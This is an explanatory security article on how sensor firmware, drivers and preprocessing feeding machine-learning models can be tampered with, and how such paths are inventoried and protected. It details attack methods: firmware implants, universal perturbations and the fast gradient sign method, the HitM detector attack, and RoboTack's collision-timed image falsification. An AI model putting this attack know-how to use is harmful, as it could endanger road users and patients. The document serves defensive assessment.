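# Compromised sensor drivers and preprocessing firmware: how machine-learning inputs are tampered with and protected

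## The path from a sensor to a model

Machine-learning models that act on the physical world, such as those in driver-assistance systems, factory inspection, face-recognition checks and voice assistants, depend on sensors for their input. A camera, a microphone or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produces electrical signals, which a series of chips and programs turns into a *tensor*, the array of numbers that a model takes as its input. The *input path* is everything that handles the data between the sensing element and the model. Much of this path is software. *Firmware* is software inside a device, such as a camera, that runs the device. A *driver* is operating-system code that controls a device and passes its data to other programs. *Preprocessing* turns sensor data into the form a model expects, through steps such as decoding, resizing and normalising.

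Most of these components must change the data to do their job, and a malicious or faulty one can change it wrongly. The model then works from a false input, even though its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are intact. Malicious code can enter the path through a *supply-chain compromise*, tampering with a component before or during manufacture, delivery, update or maintenance. The code can then stay inactive as an *implant* until a trigger arrives. Anyone securing such a path or assessing its security needs to know what code runs in it, who supplied that code and what it can alter. The path of a single camera frame to an image classifier illustrates most of these points.

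### From light to a digital frame

In a camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels, light falls on a grid of 2,073,600 light-sensitive cells, and circuits on the same chip convert the charge in each cell into a number. At 10 bits a pixel, each number can take 1,024 values, and a frame is 20,736,000 bits, or about 2.59 MB. At 30 frames a second, the camera produces roughly 78 MB every second, and any cryptographic protection has to keep up with that rate. The raw pixels still have to be processed into a picture. *Camera Signal Processing*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that cameras commonly have a red, green or blue filter over each cell, so each pixel holds one colour and lacks the other two.

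The sensor's manufacturer, such as Sony or OmniVision, designs the chip's internal logic and any firmware on it. That logic can crop the image, merge neighbouring pixels, and scale or flip the result, using settings selected by the driver on the host computer. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Using camera sensor drivers*, most sensor drivers offer only preset configurations. The settings also determine the interval between frames, which equals the number of pixel positions in a frame, including blank ones at the edges, divided by the rate at which the chip reads them. At 74.25 million pixels a second, a frame of 2,200 by 1,125 positions takes one thirtieth of a second. Adding blank positions slows the stream without changing any individual image. In a USB camera, firmware or hardware inside the camera sets the frame rate, so the host has less control over it.

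Some sensors receive their firmware from the host. According to Raspberry Pi's *AI Camera* documentation, the driver for the camera's Sony IMX500 sensor loads the firmware files when the camera starts. Unless the sensor verifies those files itself, anyone who can replace them on the host can change what the sensor runs.

### Across the link and into memory

The frame leaves the sensor over a data link. In phones, laptops, drones and many cars, this link uses CSI-2, a protocol from 2005. The MIPI Alliance, the industry association behind it, describes it in *MIPI CSI-2* as the most widely implemented embedded camera interface in the world. Chip makers supply the circuits at both ends of the link, and longer cables, such as those in cars, may need bridge chips in between.

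Links of this kind guard mainly against accidental errors. The extensions to CSI-2 in MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* include a cyclic redundancy check, which detects transmission errors using a short number computed from the data, and a frame counter, which detects lost or repeated frames. Neither uses a secret, so someone who alters a frame can pass both tests by computing a matching check value and supplying the expected count. The extensions did not protect against deliberate tampering until version 2.0, in April 2024. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that without such protection, a host accepts fabricated video sent over CSI-2 as its own camera's output.

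On the host, a receiver circuit writes the frame into memory that the driver has set aside. Sensor makers, chip makers and open-source developers write these drivers. On most computers, a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, has far more access than it needs. A malicious driver could drop, delay, repeat or rewrite frames.

### The image signal processor

Next the raw frame goes through an *image signal processor* (ISP), the hardware and firmware that turn sensor readings into a viewable image. The ISP may sit inside the sensor chip or in the host's processor, and OpenMV's *The ISP pipeline* describes both arrangements as common. Qualcomm, for instance, builds its own ISP, Spectra, into its phone processors.

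The stages vary by vendor, but a typical ISP first subtracts the signal the sensor gives in complete darkness, brightens the edges of the image where the lens passes less light, and reduces noise. It then estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, corrects the colours and compresses the range of brightness. At 8 bits per colour, the frame has grown to about 6.2 MB, and two thirds of its colour values began as estimates.

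An ISP's colour correction changes pixel values considerably even in normal operation. Slides on open-source camera software from the 2026 FOSDEM conference show one camera's correction for warm lamplight, in which the new red value is 2.022 times the old red, minus 0.419 times the green, minus 0.603 times the blue. A pixel with red 150, green 100 and blue 80 gets a new red of about 213 under this correction and about 202 under the same camera's correction for cooler light. A wrong estimate of the lighting therefore shifts colours across the whole frame, even when every component is working.

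Software outside the ISP makes many of these choices. Code on the host's main processor or a small controller usually calculates exposure and white balance. According to the *Camera Tuning Guide* for libcamera, an open-source camera system for Linux and other platforms, a *tuning file* supplies the calibrated parameters while the camera runs. Because this file contains only settings, a review of only executable code would miss it.

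Buyers can seldom inspect the ISP. In a post on its work with Raspberry Pi, libcamera (2020) complained that camera vendors treated their image-processing algorithms as trade secrets and that none had published the code. Open replacements exist, but the Fedora Project, in *IPU6 camera support*, called it unrealistic to expect them to match proprietary software that vendors tune for each laptop model. Cao, in *Intel IPU6 Driver*, describes the IPU6 as an image processor that has its own firmware and reads and writes system memory through address tables that the driver maintains. A separate security engine must authenticate the firmware before it can run.

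A classifier's answer can depend on which image signal processor (ISP) processed the raw frame. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) added an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change computed to make a model err, to raw frames before they entered the ISP. They designed it to deceive the classifier behind one chosen ISP without changing the same classifier's answers behind others. It deceived the classifier behind the chosen ISP in up to 92% of cases. The experiment used then-current image classifiers, two commercial ISPs and two simple software ISPs.

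### Decoding, resizing and normalising

Cameras usually compress the finished image, for example as a JPEG or H.264 video, and a decoder on the host decompresses it. Compression normally discards some detail, so the decoded pixels differ slightly from the ISP's output even when nothing is wrong. The decoder usually comes from an open-source library or the operating system. The team that deploys the model writes the remaining steps or copies them from the model's documentation.

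PyTorch is a software library for building and running models. Its *resnet50* describes how to prepare images for ResNet-50, a long-established classifier with 1,000 categories. With the older of two sets of weights, the code scales the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, so a 1920 by 1080 image becomes about 455 by 256. It then crops a 224 by 224 square from the centre. That square covers about 945 by 945 pixels of the original, so about 57% of the frame never reaches the model. With three colours, the tensor has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

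Normalising then changes the scale of those values. A red value of 128 becomes 0.502 after division by 255. The code subtracts 0.485, an average for red, and divides by 0.229, a measure of how widely red values spread:

(128 / 255 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ 0.074

The green and blue channels use different constants, so the same 128 becomes about 0.205 in green and 0.426 in blue. A neutral grey pixel therefore enters the model as three different numbers, none of which a person would recognize as a brightness.

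The newer weights for the same network expect a first resize to 232 pixels instead of 256, and PyTorch warns that there is no standard way to preprocess images for its pretrained models. Wrong constants or a poor resizing method often raise no error because the tensor still has the right shape. An attacker can also exploit the resizing step.

These steps can also run inside the camera instead of on the host. In Raspberry Pi's AI Camera, a small ISP in the camera module crops and scales the raw data into the input tensor, and the network runs in the same module. Applications normally receive the results but not the input tensor, which Raspberry Pi makes available for debugging. This design gives the host's driver and libraries less opportunity to alter the input, but the input's integrity depends more on the sensor's firmware.

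### Lidar and microphones

In a lidar, more of the path lies inside the device. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) describes a sensor that emits coded laser pulses, detects their echoes and uses embedded processors to filter the signals and pack the results into a *point cloud*, a set of points in three dimensions. The sensor calculates distance from the delay of each echo. A delay of 200 nanoseconds means a surface is 30 metres away, since light covers about 60 metres there and back, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. If the sensor passes on only the finished points, the vehicle's computer cannot recompute them from the raw echoes. Third-party vendors often write the firmware, and according to Hallyburton and Pajic, the companies that build lidars into vehicles rarely inspect it. They built a firmware implant that could add and remove points.

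A microphone path carries far less data. For speech, a converter commonly takes 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, which produces 32 kB of data per second. Firmware in an audio chip or software on the host may then cancel echoes, suppress noise and even out the volume. Preprocessing for a speech model often cuts the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, then computes the energy in 80 frequency bands for each window. This turns a second of speech into about 8,000 values. Noise suppression deserves close attention in any review because code that removes background noise can also remove words.

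### Why a model cannot tell a false tensor from a true one

A trained classifier is a fixed function. ResNet-50, for example, takes in 150,528 numbers and returns 1,000 scores, and the input does not include which device produced the numbers, when, or through what code. If a driver replaces today's frame with yesterday's frame of an empty road, the model receives a genuine camera image and returns the same output as yesterday. Better training cannot fix this, because any function of the frame alone returns the same output for the same input. Cruder forgeries may leave statistical traces, but detecting a faithful replay requires information from outside the frame, such as the time, earlier frames or another sensor.

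Patuck's *Software updates for Raspberry Pi AI products* announced "input tensor injection" for the AI Camera, an official debugging feature that lets developers run stored images through the network on the device. The network processes these images as it would a live scene.

Checking the model file does not detect tampered inputs either. The usual check computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the publisher's. A match is good evidence that the right model will run, but the hash does not cover the inputs the model will receive. Accuracy tests on stored images also miss tampering in the sensor, its driver or the ISP, because stored images bypass all three.

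### Attacks that start elsewhere

Tampering inside the path is easily confused with other attacks on perception, which need different defences. A sticker on a road sign, or an object shaped to mislead a detector, changes the scene, but the camera records it correctly and all the later code works as intended. A laser or projector aimed at the sensor changes what the sensing element measures. Hallyburton and Pajic note that spoofing lidar this way requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor, which makes it hard to sustain against a moving vehicle. In both kinds of attack, the deception happens before the sensor's output is digitised, so even a perfectly secure input path would pass the misleading data to the model unchanged.

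A *backdoor* is a fault that someone plants in a model by manipulating its training, so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain pattern appears in its input. The sensor data can be genuine. A hash check of the model reveals the backdoor only if the publisher's own copy is clean.

A compromised input path can change the data even when the sensor measures accurately and the model is sound. An attacker outside the camera has to account for how the lens and image signal processor (ISP) alter an image. When Phan and colleagues photographed perturbed images displayed on a monitor, perturbations that ignored these effects succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with up to 95% for those that accounted for them. Malicious code that runs after the ISP avoids this problem because it can write the final pixels directly. It also doesn't depend on a particular model, since every model that reads the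 data gets the same false version.

Real attacks can combine these categories. Hallyburton and Pajic's implant waited for an external light signal, but the signal carried only a key, and the firmware falsified the data. Terminology also varies. The survey *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) uses "sensor-to-model attacks" for any attack on the integrity of sensor data, including spoofed lidar and camera data. This grouping is reasonable by effect but too coarse for choosing defences, because cryptography on the data link can expose a frame rewritten in transit but not a false echo that the sensor actually received.

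### The vocabulary of protection

A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Manufacturers sign firmware so that a device can refuse an altered file. A valid signature identifies the signer but does not show that the code is harmless, because an attacker inside the firmware vendor could alter the code before it is signed. A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag, computed with a secret key that sender and receiver share, which reveals any change to a message. It suits a video stream because it takes much less computation than a signature, and unlike a cyclic redundancy check, it cannot in practice be forged without the key. A MAC reveals only changes made after the tag is computed, so frames that the sensor's firmware falsifies before tagging will still have correct tags.

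Each of these checks depends on another component to perform it correctly. This chain ends at a *root of trust*, the hardware or code whose correctness every later security check depends on. It is often a small program in permanent memory that verifies the next program before starting it. In *attestation*, the device sends a second party a signed report of which code it is running, and that party compares the report with the versions it accepts. Hallyburton and Pajic write that attestation is not yet standard for sensors. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor whose code and memory the main operating system cannot read or change. A compromised driver cannot tamper with preprocessing inside a TEE, but it can still pass in a false frame if it handles the frame first.

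## Finding every place where code can change the data

A security review of an input path starts with an inventory of everything that can write to the data. A diagram of the intended data flow is too narrow because it omits code that doesn't process the images but can still access them, such as a Wi-Fi driver in the same kernel. For each component, the assessor records its supplier, its code and settings, how it receives updates, what checks its integrity, and which data it can read or write.

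### Building the inventory

Settings, such as an ISP's tuning file or a lidar's calibration table, need their own entries. The entry for integrity checks should also state when each check runs. A check that runs only during an update cannot detect later changes to a file. Checking at every start can reveal those changes, but it still misses changes to code already running in memory.

The last entry usually takes the most work, because many components have write access to far more than their job requires. The table below is a completed inventory for a fictional delivery robot that travels on pavements. Its camera (over CSI-2) and lidar (over Ethernet) connect to one Linux computer, where an object detector reads the data from both.

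| Component | Supplier | Code and settings | Updates | Integrity check | Can read and write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sensor | Sensor maker | Fixed logic; crop and gain settings from the driver | None for the logic | None | Writes raw frames |
| Camera driver | Camera-module maker | Kernel code; list of sensor modes | With the operating system | Signature, at every start | All kernel memory, including raw frames and lidar packets |
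| ISP | Processor maker | Closed firmware; tuning file | With the operating system | Firmware: signature, at every start. Tuning file: none | Reads raw frames; writes finished images |
| Lidar unit | Lidar maker; a contractor wrote the firmware | Closed firmware; calibration table | From a technician's laptop | Firmware: signature, during updates only. Table: checksum without a key | Reads echoes; writes points |
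| Lidar driver | Open-source project | Ordinary program; file of mounting angles | With the robot's software package | Package signature, at installation only | Reads lidar packets; writes point clouds |
| Message service, which passes data between programs | Open-source project | Ordinary program; no limits on which program may publish what | With the robot's software package | Package signature, at installation only | All images and point clouds |
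| Preprocessing | Robot builder, using open-source libraries | Resizing and normalising code; file of constants | With the robot's software package | Package signature, at installation only | Reads images and point clouds; writes tensors |
| Driver for the chip that runs the model | Processor maker | Kernel code and closed firmware | With the operating system | Signature, at every start | All kernel memory, and the tensors |
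| Kernel and Wi-Fi driver | Linux developers; Wi-Fi chip maker | Kernel code; closed Wi-Fi firmware | With the operating system | Signature, at every start | All memory on the computer |
| Update program | Robot builder | Installer; address of the update server | Updates itself | Signature, at every start | Can replace any software on the computer |
| Maintenance account | Robot builder | One password for all technicians | By hand | None | Can edit every settings file, and the lidar's calibration table |

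Eight of these eleven components can directly change a camera image before the detector uses it. The update program and the maintenance account can do so indirectly, by replacing code or settings. Only the lidar unit has no designed way to alter the image. The lidar driver is among the eight because the message service lets any program publish camera images, including false ones.

A single malicious kernel driver could also falsify both the robot's camera and lidar data, since both pass through kernel memory. A builder who relies on the two sensors to check each other might therefore miss the tampering.

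The maintenance account can edit the ISP's tuning file, the lidar's calibration table, the mounting angles and the preprocessing constants. None of the listed checks would detect those edits, not even the calibration table's checksum, which uses no key. Even a one-degree change to the lidar's recorded mounting angle would make an object 30 metres away appear 30 × tan 1° ≈ 0.52 metres to one side, enough to shift a bollard from the middle of a narrow pavement towards its edge.

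### How malicious code gets in

A component maker or contract manufacturer can add code or circuitry while building a part, and the buyer may not know which factory assembled it. Tests of normal performance are likely to miss an implant that stays inactive. Hallyburton and Pajic cite earlier research on a malicious circuit that evaded functional and structural tests as well as side-channel tests, which look for physical signs such as unusual power use. They also note that one compromised firmware image can go into an entire production run, giving the attacker access to a whole fleet. However, their experiments did not test entry through the supply chain. They developed their lidar implant in a closed research environment with technical support from the vendor.

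A firmware vendor can insert code before the manufacturer signs the finished file. *Keenadu Firmware Backdoor Infects Android Tablets via Signed OTA Updates* (2026) describes a case that the Russian security company Kaspersky found. Malicious code entered the firmware of several tablet brands, including Alldocube, during the build, and the manufacturers' signed updates then delivered it to customers. The code can collect data and control the tablet remotely, which is enough to spy on an owner, but falsifying the camera's images would be a further step.

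An attacker who takes over an update channel can compromise devices that were clean when the customer bought and inspected them. The attacker can also choose which devices receive the altered version, so a test unit in a laboratory may never get it. In the invented robot, one software package replaces the lidar driver, the message service and the preprocessing code.

Technicians need maintenance and calibration interfaces to adjust sensors in the field. According to Hallyburton and Pajic, these interfaces receive less scrutiny than the main firmware, and code signing often does not cover the settings they change. A dishonest technician or malware on a technician's laptop could misuse the interfaces.

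The remaining route, exploiting a flaw after sale, requires no insider. *Slovakia finds Russian backdoor in traffic speed cameras*, an August 2026 issue of the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, also covers an attacker who took over more than 14,500 Dahua security cameras in Ukraine and Russia. Researchers at Hunt Intelligence found that the attacker used old vulnerabilities and, on some devices, a secret account built into the product. The case is good evidence that attackers can reach large numbers of cameras after sale, but the newsletter does not report that anyone altered the video.

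### What each attacker knows about the model and the scene

Researchers call an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full access to the model, and *black-box* if not. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, tabulates 29 attacks on visual perception, of which 20 are white-box. An attacker inside the input path may know much less about the model, depending on how they got in.

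| Route of entry | Likely knowledge of the model | Likely knowledge of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Component maker or contract manufacturer | Little or none, since the part goes into many products | None in advance, but the implant can read the sensor's data |
| Firmware vendor | Perhaps the type of product, seldom the model itself | As above, with sample recordings for testing |
| Update channel | Possibly a full copy, if the same channel delivers the model | Possibly each device's location and live data |
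| Maintenance or calibration interface | A copy, if technicians can read the computer's files | The site and perhaps the usual route |
| Flaw exploited after sale | Inside the sensor, little; on the main computer, often a copy and its outputs | Live data from the compromised device |

Some attacks work even when the attacker knows nothing about the model. Crafting an adversarial perturbation normally requires a copy of the model, a similar model to practise on, or many chances to observe the model's outputs. Replaying an old frame, blanking the image or deleting the lidar points ahead of a vehicle requires none of these. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore a weak defence against a compromised sensor driver.

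An attacker can also have both access to the data path and full knowledge of the model. Li and colleagues classify HitM, a 2024 attack on an object detector, as white-box. It intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it.

The implant may have better information about the scene than the person who controls it. Hallyburton and Pajic assume an attacker who knows the trigger signal and the lidar's wavelength but not the vehicle's position or planned route, and who cannot see whether the trigger worked. Their implant, however, can read every point cloud. They decided against an implant that would activate itself when it recognised a particular scene, because the recognition code would have to run continuously, using scarce computing power and making detection more likely.

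### Five PC peripherals

In August 2026, the security engineer Schlarp described in *Everything I own, owned* how he used Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to analyse the firmware of five devices on his desk. He reports that the model worked for about 13 hours and that he wrote 98 prompts, spread over two weeks of evenings. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* identifies him as a senior security engineer at Amazon.

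| Device | Claude's working hours | Prompts | Main security finding | Did he run altered firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 Link webcam | 3.7 | 33 | Accepts altered firmware, which can keep the recording light off | Yes |
| Shure MV7 microphone | 4.2 | 32 | Weak access control; the mute light can differ from the real mute state | None reported |
| ASUS PG42UQ monitor | 1.2 | 13 | Only a simple checksum on firmware | No |
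| Elgato Cam Link 4K video-capture device | 1.5 | 10 | No protection on firmware updates | None reported |
| Elgato Key Light Mini lamp | 2.4 | 10 | Signed updates, but no check at start; he bypassed the update check | Yes |

TechRadar's summary overstates the result by saying he applied modified firmware to "a webcam, microphone and more". By his own account, he ran modified firmware on the webcam, where he changed how the recording light behaves, and on the lamp, where he changed the device's name. Neither change altered any model's input.

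Three of the devices do carry data that a model might read. The microphone has about a dozen adjustable sound-processing settings, and a web page can reach them once the user accepts a browser prompt. Changing them would alter the sound that any speech-recognition model receives. The webcam runs several small vision models for tracking faces and recognising gestures. An implant in the webcam might use them to choose which images to falsify, which would weaken the computing-power objection that Hallyburton and Pajic raised for lidar. But rewriting video convincingly as it streams is much harder than switching off a light, and Schlarp does not report trying it.

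His post is also one expert's account of devices he owned and could restart at will. Its strongest evidence is the time required, an average of 2.6 hours of mostly unattended machine work per device. Schlarp writes that firmware implants used to need a large investment for each model of device, and that he would now assume any attached device could carry one. Seeming too obscure to attack is no longer a good reason for an assessor to leave a webcam out of the inventory.

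### Slovakia's traffic cameras

On 13 August 2026 Slovakia's National Security Authority (NBU) issued a warning, *Varovanie* (2026), about several road speed cameras. It lists the NERO R-ONE, with SODASUS of Cyprus as the manufacturer, and Cordon devices from Simicon in Russia and NEROline in Croatia. NBU had analysed one borrowed NERO R-ONE at the Interior Ministry's request.

NBU's findings affect nearly every column of an inventory. It identified risks in the true origin of the hardware and software, and found communication interfaces that differed from the documentation. The product had ready-made remote-access functions whose settings the user could not fully see. The software that processed the measurements differed from what the documents declared, and its security was weak. An assessor who copied the supplier's documents into a table would have recorded the wrong interfaces and code,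 and probably the wrong supplier. Someone has to open a unit, list its chips and radios, and record which programs actually run.

According to Risky Bulletin's report on NBU's findings, a text message from one of several Russian phone numbers stored in the device could open command-line and network access. Secure Boot, which checks firmware at every start, was off, and anyone who knew a camera's network address could watch its live video without a password. *Descoperire uluitoare la noile radare de pe șoselele din Slovacia*, in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, mentions undocumented mobile-network and Wi-Fi modules and reports NBU's statement that there was no evidence of Russia exploiting the weaknesses.

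Sources disagree about the number of cameras. Tom's Hardware's *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* reported that nearly 300 had been newly installed. The ministry had already told the Slovak news agency, in TASR's *Interior Ministry Rejects Claims of Secretive Traffic Cameras Upgrade*, that the project milestone was a modernised system, not the installation of 279 radars. In Soitron's *Cameras could not have been controlled remotely* (2026), the supplier says it bought three cameras for testing and sold two of them to the ministry. The lower figure is more credible because the supplier accounts for each camera and says it has refunded the ministry for the two it sold.

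The parties also disagree about whether the two cameras were transmitting data. The interior minister said they were not, according to *Dispute Over Russian Components in Slovak Road Cameras* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster STVR. Soitron says they sent captured data over a secure channel to its software in the ministry's test environment.

Soitron denies that any foreign party could have controlled the cameras after 29 May 2026, when it connected them to its isolated internal network. The denial does not cover the preceding months. Media reports said that footage from one camera had been available at a public internet address in March, but Soitron says another company, it-s, was managing the camera then. Isolating the network would not necessarily have blocked text messages, because a mobile-network module with a working SIM card does not need that network.

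The body that certified the cameras told STVR that it had checked only how accurately they measured, not where they came from. A camera can pass that test and still contain a remote-access function that nobody has used yet.

NBU did not mention any altered image or measurement in its warning. An intruder with command-line access might have been able to alter the camera's output, but there are no reports that anyone did so or demonstrated it on the loaned unit. Of the findings, the undeclared measurement software bears most directly on data integrity, because the buyer did not know which code was turning sensor readings into evidence of an offence.

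### A patient monitor and an image-scaling driver

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of a backdoor in the firmware of the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The monitor could fetch files from an internet address fixed in its firmware, overwrite its own files with them, and send patient data to the same address. Claroty, a security company, examined the firmware and concluded that the function was more likely an insecure design than a deliberate backdoor, partly because the address appeared in the product's manuals. The motive makes little difference to an inventory, because whoever controlled that address could replace the monitor's code.

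The US Food and Drug Administration said at the time that it knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths. The monitor displays readings to staff, and the warning did not concern an AI model. If a hospital fed those readings to a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, altered firmware could falsify the model's input, but neither agency reported such a case.

Attackers exploited a flaw in Samsung's image-scaling driver, CVE-2024-44068, before the company fixed it in October 2024. In some of Samsung's Exynos processors, the driver controls the hardware that decodes and resizes JPEG images, two of the usual preprocessing steps. Because of a memory-handling error, a program already running on the phone could use the driver to gain far greater privileges. Google researchers found that the attack ended with the attacker's code running inside Android's camera server, the process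 that manages the camera for other programs.

Code in that position could plausibly change the images that apps receive, including those an app passes to a model. The researchers reported no altered images, and the attackers appear to have wanted control of the phone. They could exploit the scaling driver even when no app was using it to prepare images, so an inventory should include every image-handling driver on the device, even those the model's preprocessing never calls.

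## Judging the harm from altered camera frames

An implant in a camera's firmware or driver replaces the true frame with an altered one. The harm depends on how the altered frame changes the model's output and on whether anything later in the system compensates, such as a second sensor or a human driver. The number of altered pixels is a poor measure of harm, because the same small change might make one model confuse two breeds of dog and make another miss a pedestrian.

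### Ways to alter a frame

A *universal perturbation* is a single adversarial perturbation, δ, that works on many images. The implant adds it to every frame, so x′ = x + δ, and clips any value outside the permitted range. The implant can also paste a *patch* by overwriting one region of the frame with a computed pattern. Hiding or inserting an object also changes one region, but the result looks like an ordinary scene, such as a road without the cyclist who is actually there. The implant can also send a frame it recorded earlier instead of the current one, or add a *trigger*, the pattern that makes a backdoored model misbehave.

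| Tampering | Knowledge | Computing time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a universal perturbation | The model's weights, or a similar model to practise on | Long preparation, then one addition per value | Write access to whole frames, preferably after resizing |
| Pasting a patch | The same, and the target's position if the patch must follow an object | Long preparation, then little, unless the pattern must adapt to each frame | Write access to one region |
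| Hiding or inserting an object | The scene; nothing about the model | Heavy, since the implant must find the object and paint a plausible background in every frame | Read and write access to frames |
| Repeating old frames | What the scene should look like; nothing about the model | Almost none, but enough memory for the recording | Control over which frame goes out |
| Adding a backdoor trigger | The trigger, and the fact that the model has the backdoor | Almost none | Write access to one region, and a model that someone has already backdoored |

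These requirements limit what a small device can do. A finished 1920 by 1080 colour image has about 6.2 million values, so adding a universal perturbation 30 times a second takes about 187 million additions a second. A phone processor can do that easily, but a small controller in a cheap camera might not be able to. Freezing the picture requires storing one raw frame, which takes 2.59 MB, while storing a seven-second recording takes about 544 MB before compression.

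Attackers can also give a model false input by deleting lidar points, changing the resizing or normalising settings, or substituting a whole video feed during an identity check, but these methods need different tests.

### Why a small change can be enough

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an implant may change each value by at most e. To raise the score as far as possible, it adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever the weight is negative. The score then rises by e times the sum of the absolute weights. For a tensor of 150,528 values, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a limit of 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, the rise is:

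(8 / 255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7

A change of eight levels in pixel values is hard to see in most pictures. If the model's score is the natural logarithm of the odds that a pedestrian is present, lowering it by 4.7 reduces the model's confidence from 99% to about 47%.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because most of its changes cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.001, adding or subtracting e at random typically moves the score by about 0.012, roughly 388 times less than a computed perturbation does. A model that copes well with ordinary sensor noise may therefore still fail against a computed perturbation.

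Deep networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat one as linear near a given image. The *gradient* then plays the part of the weights: it measures how fast the model's error grows as each input value rises. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, uses this formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's error, θ its weights, x the image and y the correct answer. The method moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the error.

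The linear approximation is misleading in several ways. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can fail. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time. In a linear model, the best perturbation is the same for every image because the weights don't depend on the image. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, and only experiments can show whether one pattern works on many images. A larger input also doesn't always mean a larger risk, since models with more inputs usually have smaller weights.

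Mixing units can also make the estimate wrong. ResNet-50's preprocessing divides each colour value by about 0.23, so a pixel change of 8/255 becomes a change of about 0.14 in the tensor. An assessor who multiplies the pixel change by weights that apply to the tensor will underestimate the possible shift by a factor of more than four. The actual shift can be smaller, because a black pixel cannot become darker and resizing can blur a pattern that the implant added earlier in the path.

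### Effects on classifiers and detectors

*Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) measured how well one pattern works across images and models. The researchers limited the pattern's strength to 5% of the images' maximum value and added it to 50,000 photographs. It changed the answers of four classifiers designed between 2012 and 2015: AlexNet for 90.8% of the images, VGG-16 for 88.9%, GoogLeNet for 85.3% and ResNet-50 for 84.2%. Random noise of the same strength reduced accuracy only slightly, and had to be about as strong as the image itself to do similar damage.

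These percentages count every changed label, whether or not the original label was right. A change from one breed of dog to another counts as much as a change from a dog to a lorry, so the percentages measure how easily the classifiers' answers change but are a poor guide to harm.

The study's proposed implant works in the memory of an *accelerator*, a chip that runs the model. It places rows of the perturbation beside rows of the image and alters the code of the model's first layer to process both. That layer multiplies values by weights and adds the results, so the output is the same as if the implant had added the perturbation to the image beforehand. The stored perturbation takes up only about 74 kB because each of its 150,528 values needs just four bits. Software that inspects frames before they reach the accelerator would find no tampering, because the frames are still unaltered at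 that point.

The implant can double the number of multiplications in the first layer. Sadi and colleagues argue that the increase would escape notice because the number already varies from image to image, but they did not test this against a monitoring tool. They assumed an attacker with administrator access. They measured the error rates in PyTorch by adding the perturbation in the ordinary way, and ran the accelerator attack only in a circuit simulation.

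Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, can report false objects or miss real ones. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) points out that the usual accuracy measure for detectors falls to about zero both when false objects fill the scene and when real objects vanish. In a car, false objects might cause needless braking, while missed objects might cause a collision. An assessor should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

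Wu and colleagues' HitM attack, which Li and colleagues' survey dates to 2024, adds a universal perturbation to frames on their way from a USB camera to a computer running YOLO, a fast and widely used object detector. They computed the perturbation from 30 seconds of simulated driving on one map, with a strength limit of 8, apparently out of 255. On that map, the detector reported an average of 346 objects per frame. On six other maps, which included different weather and times of day, the average ranged from 25 to 100. With a perturbation from an earlier method, the average was at most four on every map.

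All these figures come from simulator images, and no vehicle acted on the detections. A detector that suddenly reports 100 objects in every frame would also be easy to notice. According to the paper's conclusion, the attack assumes no access to the detection system. This is true only of the computer's operating system, because computing the perturbation required the detector's weights.

Wu and colleagues also timed a version that computes a new perturbation for each frame. It processed 12.44 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, or about 80 milliseconds per frame. That was fast enough for their test videos, which ran at 10 frames per second, but too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second. Reusing a stored perturbation avoids almost all of this computation.

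### From wrong detections to collisions

A single wrong detection seldom causes a crash. Driving software usually tracks objects over many frames with a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that combines noisy measurements into a steadier estimate, and many systems also compare camera data with radar or lidar data. Kalman filters are generally designed for errors that average out to zero, so a small error that always points the same way can pass as noise while steadily pulling the estimate away from the true value.

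Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, used this weakness against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In their simulator, Apollo used two cameras and a lidar. Their malware, RoboTack, altered images from one camera to make a vehicle or pedestrian seem to vanish or move sideways. It first estimated the car's *safety potential*, the distance the car could travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needed to stop. A small neural network predicted what this margin would be after a given number of altered frames, and RoboTack attacked only when the predicted margin was low enough.

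The timing made a large difference. In 568 simulated runs designed to cause a collision, RoboTack caused 299 accidents (52.6%), while the same kind of falsified movement at random times caused 29 (5.1%). The simulator stopped when the margin fell below 4 metres, so the study counts any such run as an accident. Some of these runs might have ended without contact.

The study's best-known figure, that RoboTack caused 33 times more emergency braking than random attacks, exaggerates the effect of timing. The random attacks in that comparison also had randomly chosen targets and took place in a different driving scenario. In matching scenarios, RoboTack forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs, about 2.8 times as many as the 230 of 851 when only the timing was random.

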